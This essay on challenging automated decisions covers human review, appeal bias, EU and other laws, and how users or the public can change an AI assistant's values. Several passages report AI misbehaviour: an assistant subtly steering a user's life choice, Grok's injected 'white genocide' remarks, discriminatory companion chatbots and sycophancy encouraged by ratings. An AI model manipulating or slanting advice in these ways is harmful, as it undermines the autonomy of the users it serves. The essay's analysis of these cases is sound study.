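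A reviewer can also defer without any bias in favour of machines. If she sees only the information the software used, has thirty seconds per case and must justify every reversal to her manager, confirming the decision is the easy choice. The remedies are therefore mostly practical: more time, information the software didn't have, and authority to decide. The organisation can also ask for her view before showing her the software's, and include a few decisions it knows are wrong among her cases. If she confirms 95% of both the wrong decisions and the sound ones, her review isn't adding anything.

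Some scholars think the greater danger is too much human involvement. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) questions the impulse to require a human in the loop whenever the stakes are high, citing evidence that automation performs well in fields such as health care and transport. If the software is usually right, a reviewer who disregards it can do harm.

Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer working independently gets 90% of cases right. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 45 of the 50 mistakes but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct refusals, so wrong decisions double from 50 to 100. Now suppose she reviews only the 100 applicants who appeal, 40 of whom were wrongly refused. She corrects 36 mistakes and makes 6 new ones, which leaves 20 wrong decisions in total.

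Lobel's point is therefore stronger against routine human review than against appeals. If people know better than the software when it has misjudged them, the decisions they appeal are the ones most likely to be wrong. They often provide new evidence as well. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. A lender that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a bad loan might accept the reviewer's extra approvals even if she reviewed everyone.

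### Who appeals and who doesn't

The assumption that 40 of the 50 wrongly refused people would appeal was generous. Suppose instead that 80% of wrongly refused people learn that they can appeal, 10% of those do so, and half of these win. The procedure then corrects only 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4%, of the wrong refusals. The organisation could still truthfully announce that it upholds half of all justified appeals.

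The people whom software harms most may be the least able to complain. Collins and colleagues cite estimates that a Dutch system for checking childcare benefits led to false fraud accusations against as many as 26,000 people between 2013 and 2019. The system included a second nationality among its indicators of possible fraud. As with Robodebt, many of those accused had low incomes, and some had precarious citizenship rights. Collins and colleagues argue that such people are less likely to challenge a government decision and may be unable to afford legal proceedings if they try.

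Social media appeals have similar gaps. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are) studied people who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex educators and sex workers, and found loopholes in the automated appeals that left room for discrimination and fraud. Better-off people may avoid automated systems altogether. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and gives content moderation as one example, where most users receive bulk automated judgements and a select few receive human review.

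An organisation can shift some of the work of appealing away from the person harmed. For *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held workshops with affected users, who asked for someone to represent them, better communication and more compassion in the design. The free objection service in Amsterdam is a modest form of representation. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* goes further and proposes that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, instead of the individual having to show that it wasn't. This would help people with little time or education more than a clearer form would, because an operator that can't defend its decision would lose even to a badly argued appeal.

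### Changing the rule through appeals

An individual appeal is a weak way to contest a rule. Vaccaro and her colleagues describe the case of Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook suspended him, because the company then had a "real name" policy. Restoring one man's account corrects a mistake about his name but leaves open whether Facebook should judge people's names at all. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) argue more broadly that automated moderation settles on a single trade-off between values on questions that a democratic public would keep debating, and gives people no adequate way to dispute it.

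The usual reply is that single cases expose general faults. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* says that challenging one government decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. An appeal does this only if someone looks for the general fault. Once the seasonal worker had shown that averaging produced a false debt, the agency could have rechecked every debt calculated the same way, without waiting for anyone else to complain. Such automatic review helps people who never appeal, and it avoids the extra mistakes a reviewer would make by reconsidering every case.

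Collective complaints can help people outside the system find patterns in its decisions. Ten people with the same unexplained refusal can compare their letters and notice that they all took parental leave, which none of them could have worked out alone. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeal cases so that people can find others in the same position. Publication would need some care, because an appeal about benefits or health can contain details that a person wouldn't want a neighbour to recognise.

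Organisations can also study their own appeal records, but these can mislead. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 100 of the refusals in each are wrong. Of the people wrongly refused, 20 appeal in the wealthier district and 2 in the poorer one, and all of them win. The records show ten times as many errors in the wealthier district, though the true rates are equal. If developers retrained the model on the outcomes of these appeals, it would mainly get better at judging people who appeal. A check of 200 randomly chosen refusals from each district would find about 20 errors in each, regardless of who had appealed.

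If the bank studies only the appeals it upheld, it will find wrong incomes and missing contracts but no faults in the threshold itself. The man with an estimate of 0.80, refused under the threshold of 0.83, loses his appeal because the bank applied its rule correctly, and so does everyone else who makes his argument. To find these objections, the bank would have to sort the rejected appeals by the reason people gave, then send those about the threshold to the executive who can change it.

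## Legal rights to challenge automated systems

The bank can choose whether to sort its appeals this way, but the law gives the loan applicant some rights, mostly to information, a human reviewer and a reply. The man with the job offer has very few, because nearly all of these rights apply only to decisions about a person, and he received only advice.

### The European rule on automated decisions

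Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rule back to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour. A European directive broadened the restriction in 1995. Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

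Article 22 applies when three things are true:

1. Someone makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

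Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer really weighs the software's estimate before refusing a loan, the article does not apply, and the applicant loses both the protection of its prohibition and the right to contest the decision. European regulators have insisted since 2017 that the officer's review must be more than a token one, but the applicant cannot see how long the officer spent on her file.

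The right to contest also doesn't specify a procedure, as Kaminski and Urban's comparison showed. The bank normally has a month to respond to her request, and if it stands by its refusal, she has to complain to a data protection authority or sue.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, and for years it was unclear which of the two was accountable to the applicant. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the EU case usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

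On that view, she could not have got a full explanation from anyone. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, was not considered to have made a decision. The judges avoided this result by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The judges also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if no individual invokes it.

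An applicant who wants to use this ruling has to show how heavily the lender relied on the score, and the lender holds most of that information. The judgment sets no numerical threshold for reliance. A bank that refuses 98% of people below a certain score plainly draws strongly on it, but a refusal rate of 70% would be open to argument.

The German statute in the case forbids lenders to use scores calculated exclusively from addresses. This gives an applicant judged only by her neighbourhood a legal objection to the choice of input, which is rare. But she loses that objection if the bank combines her address with her income, which it has good reason to do.

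### What the explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It did so because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as insufficient. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

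An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Viennese court recommended that she receive her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check the agency's answer.

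In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that had excluded trade secrets from access as a general rule.

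They reasoned that people need an explanation in order to contest a decision, and thought it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. That seems a little odd, because this kind of counterfactual explanation might help an applicant to apply again but, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed, can't establish that refusing her was a mistake.

The bank's threshold of 0.83 is arguably part of the procedure it applied to her, although the judgment doesn't discuss thresholds. The costs of 5 and 1 used to set the threshold are harder to count as part of that procedure, because they explain why the bank adopted its rule rather than how it used her data. The man with the estimate of 0.80 might therefore learn which rule excluded him but not why the bank adopted it.

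### A large fine under Article 22

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers, represented by a human rights organisation. Uber's software had suspended or blocked drivers without human involvement when it flagged suspected fraud or when their customer ratings fell below a threshold. Uber had also failed to tell the drivers adequately that these decisions were automated. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate, plans to appeal, and says it ended the last of these practices in 2022.

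The fine makes it expensive to ignore Article 22, but it doesn't repay a driver's lost earnings, and it came four years after the practices had stopped. The regulator objected to the lack of human review and the lack of information, not to the ratings threshold itself. Uber could have kept the same threshold under Article 22 if it had employed reviewers who really considered each case.

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and entitles the worker to an explanation and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

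### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The proposal would have let a bank claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if its staff could have made the decision themselves. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

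The governments in the Council of the EU dropped the idea early. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to omit the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could begin, and the original Article 22 remains in force until they finish.

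Another part of the Council's position could affect challenges indirectly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation could treat a request for access to personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Rijo notes that most people discover automated decisions through access requests. It matters that the organisation must prove this intention, because someone who repeats a request after getting useless replies could look much like someone trying to cause trouble.

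### Newer rights for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a more useful right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of the applicant's data, so the lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. If the applicant asks, the lender must explain the assessment, consider their view and review its decision. But the lender does the review itself and can apply the same lending policy again.

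Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for anyone affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems. These include most systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, students or job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reconsider the decision. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it may add little for someone refused a consumer loan.

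It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 already applies. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the Omnibus, adopted in June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, so its starting date appears unaffected. However, that chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the act's annex, which includes credit scoring. The applicant's reading seems better, but the bank's is arguable.

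People affected by an AI system may not know that one was used, so they may not know to ask for an explanation. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert records that the Omnibus agreement set new dates for this duty. People may therefore have a right to an explanation of these systems for more than a year before the AI Act requires organisations to tell them the systems are being used.

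Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the authority that supervises AI products if they have grounds to think someone has broken the act. The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected, so a consumer group could complain about a bank's model. The authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to rule on each one.

### What these rights do for the refused applicant

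If the bank's record is wrong, European law lets the applicant demand a copy of her data, have errors corrected, and ask for a review of the refusal. If the record is right but the estimate is wrong, she can still ask for a review and present her job contract, but the bank does not have to train ten models and tell her how many would have accepted her.

She can object to the use of software itself only if no person was meaningfully involved and none of the exceptions applies. The bank will probably rely on the exception for contracts, and she and the bank would then have to argue about whether automation was necessary.

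None of these provisions gives her a right to dispute the threshold itself. For that she would need a law that limits where the bank can set it, and the main one is discrimination law. A threshold that excludes far more women than men might be unlawful unless the bank can justify it. If the threshold affects all groups alike, the man with the estimate of 0.80 has no such argument, and the bank can lawfully answer him by citing its policy.

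### Appeals against online platforms

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, contains a far more detailed appeal procedure. Users can appeal when an online platform removes or hides their post, suspends their account or stops them earning money from their content. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform refused to act. The platform must give reasons to the user it restricts and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. It may not decide them solely by automated means. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaints procedure.

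The user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, since the platform pays most of the fees, and the body normally has to decide within 90 days. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission.

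That rate doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate, because users choose which cases to pursue. The rulings don't bind the platforms, so a user can win and still not get her post back. The bodies mostly judge whether a platform applied the law and its own rules correctly, which leaves out users who object to the rules themselves.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to disclose the main criteria by which they recommend content, and the largest must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Someone who objects to how a personalised feed influences her can switch it off without proving that it harmed her, but she can't do the same with the values of an AI assistant.

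### Outside the European Union

| Law | Who can use it, and when | What the organisation must provide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026 | Anyone subject to a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Decisions in which a human was meaningfully involved |
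| California: rules on automated decision-making technology, with duties from 1 January 2027 | Residents, when a business lets software replace human judgement on lending, housing, education, work or health care | Notice beforehand, an explanation on request, and usually either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision | Advertising, and personal data already covered by federal financial privacy law |
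| Nigeria: section 37 of the Data Protection Act 2023 | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest | Decisions in which a human took part |

The British reform reversed the European default by allowing organisations to automate significant decisions as long as they provide the safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A refused applicant in London still has the right to contest the refusal, but she can no longer object that the bank lacked one of the European grounds for automating it. She may also find it harder to hold a credit agency responsible for its score, because the SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts.

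California's new rules would do little for the applicant. The state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules don't apply to most bank loans. She would depend on older federal laws. These require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing her and let her dispute mistakes in her credit file, but she has no general right to have the refusal reviewed.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given her more rights, including an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to June 2026 and have since reportedly replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. Both laws cover consequential decisions about people, such as loans and jobs, so neither would help the man with the job offer.

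Nigeria's provision closely follows the European one. Nairametrics reports that the country's data protection commission has warned about automated decisions in employment and lending. So far, the commission's enforcement has been more visible on other issues, such as the privacy and data transfer violations for which it fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 766 million naira in July 2025.

### What the man with the job offer could invoke

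Suppose the man lives in the EU, which has the most laws that might help him. He took the job, his relationship ended, and he then read an audit showing that his assistant favours careers.

The rights to contest and to an explanation are no use to him, because nobody made a decision about him. His conversations are still personal data under the GDPR, so he can ask for a copy. If the assistant has stored a note that he puts his career first, he can have it corrected or deleted. That would be a remedy for someone whose assistant still relies on what they wanted fifteen years ago, but it would not change the model's general lean.

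He may also be able to object to the developer using his conversations for training. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council wants to presume that AI companies have a legitimate interest in using such data, and refers to the existing right to object. But objecting would remove only his own conversations from the training data, which would hardly affect the next model.

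Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, comes closest to his complaint. It bans an AI system if all of the following hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
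4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect on the man's choice is enough, so he need not show that the developer intended it. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The words "another person" could include his partner, and she could file a complaint under Article 85 herself.

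He would probably still fail. An assistant that says more about the salary than the relationship, because the web texts it learned from did so, is hardly using a manipulative technique. He would also have to show that he would otherwise have stayed. A claim against an employer that secretly instructs its career app to play down family life would be much stronger. Even then, the likely outcome is an order or a fine (up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a company), and neither would compensate him.

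EU consumer law forbids companies to mislead people into buying things. Hidden paid promotion is a standard example, such as a shop steering readers towards sponsored books without telling them. But taking a job isn't a purchase, so the man might do better by arguing that the company misled him into subscribing by advertising its assistant as impartial when it knew about the audit. If he won, he might get back a few months' fees.

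The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, and the EU's code of practice for them lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. Developers owe this duty to the EU's AI Office, and users can't demand to see the assessments.

### Whether the law should cover influence

European law gave CK a right to an explanation after being refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, but it gives nobody a right to an explanation of advice that may have helped to end a relationship. This difference is hard to justify by what is at stake for the person. A better justification is that a refusal removes an option, while a person who receives advice is still free to disagree with it. That argument is fair when the person can assess the advice, but weaker when they can't tell that it is slanted.

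Lawmakers already regulate influence they consider dangerous enough. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and the Digital Services Act lets users switch off profiling. Extending the law to assistants that influence important personal choices would fit this pattern.

Free expression is the most serious reason for caution. Advice is speech, and people have a right to receive it as well as to give it. Some users want direct advice, such as whether to take a job. Developers who risked a lawsuit whenever their assistant changed someone's priorities would probably make it avoid such questions or answer them with bland lists. American constitutional law would be a particular obstacle to such lawsuits. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court described a platform's choices about what to show in a feed as protected expression, but courts have not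 settled how far this reasoning extends to AI-generated text.

Somebody would also have to decide how much weight career and family deserve. A government that set this balance for every assistant would have more power over its citizens' values than any developer now has, and citizens could not avoid it by switching to a rival assistant.

Proving harm is difficult for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear. Let *p*₀ be the share of people who make a certain choice without the influence and *p*₁ the share who make it with the influence. If the influence pushes nobody the other way, then among people who made the choice under the influence, the chance that it changed a given person's mind is

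(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

In civil cases, courts in some countries ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The chance that an AI system's influence caused a person's choice exceeds one half only if the influence more than doubles the share of people who make that choice. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, favourable suggestions raised the share from 35% to 45%. The chance for any one person who made the choice is therefore 10/45, or 22%, so nobody could prove their case from these figures.

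In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book after seeing neutral descriptions, compared with 61.2% when the assistant persuaded them openly and 40.7% when it hid its intent. The chance that persuasion made the difference is therefore 56% when it was open and 34% when it was concealed. Since 56% would just be enough to hold the company responsible, a court that relied on such figures would reach the strange result of holding it responsible for open persuasion but not for concealed persuasion.

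This is a strong argument against relying on individual claims for damages, but it doesn't rule out collective enforcement. A regulator doesn't need to identify who changed their minds, because the comparison between groups shows that some people did. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the AI Act. But they could sue only where an assistant breaks an existing rule, and an unintended lean probably doesn't break one.

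Keeping evidence also puts privacy at risk. To show what an assistant told him two years ago, the man would need a record of the conversation. A law that made companies keep such records would expose many people's most private questions to leaks and court orders. Tests on artificial users would avoid this, but they measure the assistant's behaviour and not its effect on people.

A narrower right would avoid much of the difficulty. The law could require deployers to disclose any instruction to favour one kind of choice, and require developers to give a reasoned answer when someone presents good evidence that an assistant favours one. Nobody would have to prove that the assistant harmed a particular person, and companies would remain free to choose its values. Disclosure would not undo the influence, since a bias sways people even when they know about it, and companies might answer with boilerplate.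 A developer could also reply that it thinks ambition is good for people and leave the assistant unchanged, but the man, his partner and anyone else could then dispute that position.

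## How users and the public can change an AI assistant's values

No law yet gives the man that right, so he depends on what developers choose to publish and what feedback they choose to consider. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have a long public specification of how the company wants its assistant to answer people like him.

Other developers publish less. Google publishes a short list of policy guidelines for its Gemini app. xAI began publishing system prompts for its assistant Grok in May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Outsiders can check a published prompt for such changes.

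### What the specifications promise

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and the assistant should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. OpenAI calls companies that build apps on its models "developers", but they are deployers in the sense used so far.

| Level | Who can change the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the specification | No help with creating biological weapons |
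| System | OpenAI, which can vary it by product or type of user | Different rules for different ages |
| Developer | The company that builds the app | An employer's instructions for its career-advice app |
| User | The user or the app company, by an explicit instruction | Objectivity |
| Guideline | The user or the app company, even by implication | No swearing, unless someone asks for a realistic pirate |

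The instructions of the employer with the career-advice app outrank those of the app's users. Since objectivity is a user-level default, the employer can apparently switch it off with an explicit instruction that users may never see. OpenAI does set a limit, saying it will not allow anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, but the employer could argue that encouraging ambition does neither.

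OpenAI promises more to users of ChatGPT itself. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or wasted time in the app. OpenAI encourages other companies to adopt these principles but doesn't require it. It trusts that overly restrictive companies will be less competitive, but competition is weak protection against influence that customers don't notice.

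Anthropic's specification for Claude, which it calls a constitution, contains in its January 2026 version a short list of things Claude must never do, whoever asks, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Companies that build on Claude can change or restrict its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can make further changes within the limits those companies set. A company may not turn Claude against its users' basic interests, for instance by having it manipulate them psychologically. Anthropic also gives Claude a test that closely resembles Thaler and Sunstein's publicity test. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation.

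Both companies want their assistants to give balanced answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them "with an agenda". Elsewhere in the specification, the company counts selective emphasis as steering. Advice that dwells on the salary and mentions the relationship only in passing fits that description well. But the rule forbids steering with an agenda, and an assistant that picked up its leaning from web text may not have one.

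A second rule also comes close to covering his case. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world, with examples about relationship advice and loneliness. The section mainly addresses the risk that people will become isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. The man could argue that treating his partner as an obstacle goes against the spirit of the rule, but OpenAI could reply that moving to another city for work doesn't make anyone dependent on ChatGPT.

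Some of the values in these documents are easy to spot and dispute. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and it breaks the specification if it emphasises the need to justify the business ethically first. OpenAI bases this on intellectual freedom and on not judging users. Someone whose father died of lung cancer might think OpenAI has the balance wrong, and can point to the exact sentence they object to. The loan applicant can't do this because her bank doesn't disclose its threshold.

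OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing, that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The man could therefore send the company his audit and ask which one the career lean is. OpenAI would then have either a bug to fix or a feature to defend, but it doesn't have to reply.

### Whether models follow them

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the specification, for four reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the text, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and can't cover every situation in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations. OpenAI usually writes the specification to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead, so readers can't be sure whether a given rule describes today's assistant or the next one.

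OpenAI has released test scenarios to measure how well its models follow its rules, aiming to cover as many rules as possible with a few examples each. It reports that newer models comply better, but acknowledges that part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules. A few examples per rule can reveal a blatant failure but would probably miss a bias that only appears over thousands of answers.

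*SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025), a broader test by outside researchers, used software to turn more than 100 published rules into test questions and had developers' own models judge the answers. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20% among 16 models from six developers. Using developers' own models as judges makes the test rather generous, since a developer's model should be good at recognising what the developer meant.

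*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) is more relevant to the job offer, because its scenarios forced models to choose between two legitimate values. Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios, and found more than 70,000 in which the models' responses diverged significantly. OpenAI's models were much more likely to violate the company's specification in the scenarios where they disagreed most with each other. The models that Zhang's team used as judges often disagreed about whether a response complied.

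If, under its specification, an assistant should care about a user's long-term well-being and also respect his choices, it could comply by advising him either to move or to stay. A user who complains that the assistant broke its own rules may therefore be unable to prove it.

### Changing one's own assistant

The man with the job offer can change the advice he gets without the developer's help. ChatGPT has settings for its basic style and tone, and for characteristics such as warmth and emoji use, but these affect its manner more than its priorities. Custom instructions, which the app applies to every conversation, can do more to change those priorities. For example, the man could write that he wants any advice about work to give his relationship the same weight as his career.

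OpenAI has a sensible reason for requiring an explicit instruction before its assistant gives up a default such as objectivity. Without that requirement, the assistant might infer from a few remarks that a user is ambitious and gradually slant its advice to suit them. An explicit instruction keeps the change visible to the user who made it. But users can only write instructions to address a slant they already suspect, and to check whether an instruction worked, they would have to ask the same question many times with and without it.

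Users can also try to correct an assistant in conversation. People who use AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, sometimes put a lot of effort into this. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms about discriminatory remarks by companions. They also interviewed 20 people who had posted complaints and tried to correct their companions. The interviewees came from six countries, had used companions for more than six months and spent at least five hours a week with them. During the interviews, the interviewees also tried to correct a biased companion while explaining their thinking.

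The researchers identified seven strategies. Some participants used the app's tools to erase, regenerate or rewrite a reply, or to give it a low rating. Others reasoned with the companion, tried gentle persuasion or got angry at it. Participants also changed the character by editing its profile or by briefly stepping out of the role-play to tell it to stop.

Most of these corrections worked only partly, as far as participants could tell. Those who erased a remark found that the companion soon said something similar. When users stepped out of the role-play, the companion usually apologized quickly, but one user thought the character's underlying bias was still there. Participants had more faith in patient teaching, which one compared to raising a child. Two others argued with a companion for hours, failed to change it and felt much worse afterwards. Fan and colleagues asked only for participants'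 impressions of short-term success, so nobody knows how long any of the corrections lasted.

The sample is also favourable because the remarks were crude enough for everybody in it to notice the problem. One companion told a user that it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman". A slight preference for careers would be much harder to notice.

One participant thought that after many gentle conversations, their messages accounted for about 80% of the companion's personality. But they added that the same companion would make discriminatory remarks again if they talked to it from a new account. They had changed only their own copy, not the default behaviour that everyone else gets.

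That difference is easy to overlook, because correcting your own assistant can feel like correcting the whole system. All 20 participants sometimes thought of their companion as a baby that learns from the people around it, and one hoped that good users could improve it for everyone. The developer decides whether that happens. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about a job offer that would strain a relationship, and 2% of them have written an instruction about it. The other 98,000 get the default. The man's partner is affected by whatever he has set up, but she can't change the default or his instructions.

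Ratings and reports are the usual way for one person to influence an assistant's default behavior. In one study, nine of the 20 participants gave low ratings, some with detailed reasons, although one of them doubted that a single rating would have much effect. Feedback does change assistants when enough users agree. OpenAI says that a March 2026 update directly reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. People are less likely to report a change in their own priorities, and ratings can also encourage sycophancy.

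Fan and colleagues worry that companies will leave the correction of bias to users, and that people with technical knowledge or emotional energy to spare will do most of it. Letting one person's corrections reach everyone is also risky. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016, and it soon began posting racist messages. So a developer has a good reason not to let individual users change the default, which makes it more important for the public to have some other way to change it.

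### Asking a sample of the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to let the public write an assistant's principles in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region, used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. They could also add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

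Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To choose statements, the researchers used a score that is high only if both groups tend to agree. Leaving aside a small correction for statements with few votes, it is

consensus score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 has 700 members and group 2 has 300. If 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 agree with a statement, 69% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.18. If 65% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 agree with another statement, slightly fewer participants support it overall (63.5%), but it scores 0.39. The score therefore prevents a large group from imposing its views on a small one.

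The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into a constitution and trained a small version of Claude on it, and another on Anthropic's own principles at the time. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The publicly trained model showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Both were research models, but Anthropic later added a principle from this experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

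Because of its scoring rule, the method is much better at identifying shared values than at settling disagreements. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty, or liberty above the common good, failed because the two groups disagreed about them. Statements ranking career above family would probably have failed for the same reason. But an assistant still has to give career or family more weight when someone asks about a job offer, so how it handles the most disputed values depends on the rest of its training.

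In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its specification, as its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with the specification, and it turned the disagreements into proposals for change. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, the company adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also released the data so other researchers could check or reuse it.

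Ranking answers has one advantage over voting on principles, which is that participants see alternatives side by side, as the man with the job offer never did. If one answer began with the salary and another with the couple's life together, participants could say which they preferred even if they had never noticed their own assistant favoring one side. This works only if somebody thinks to include such a pair.

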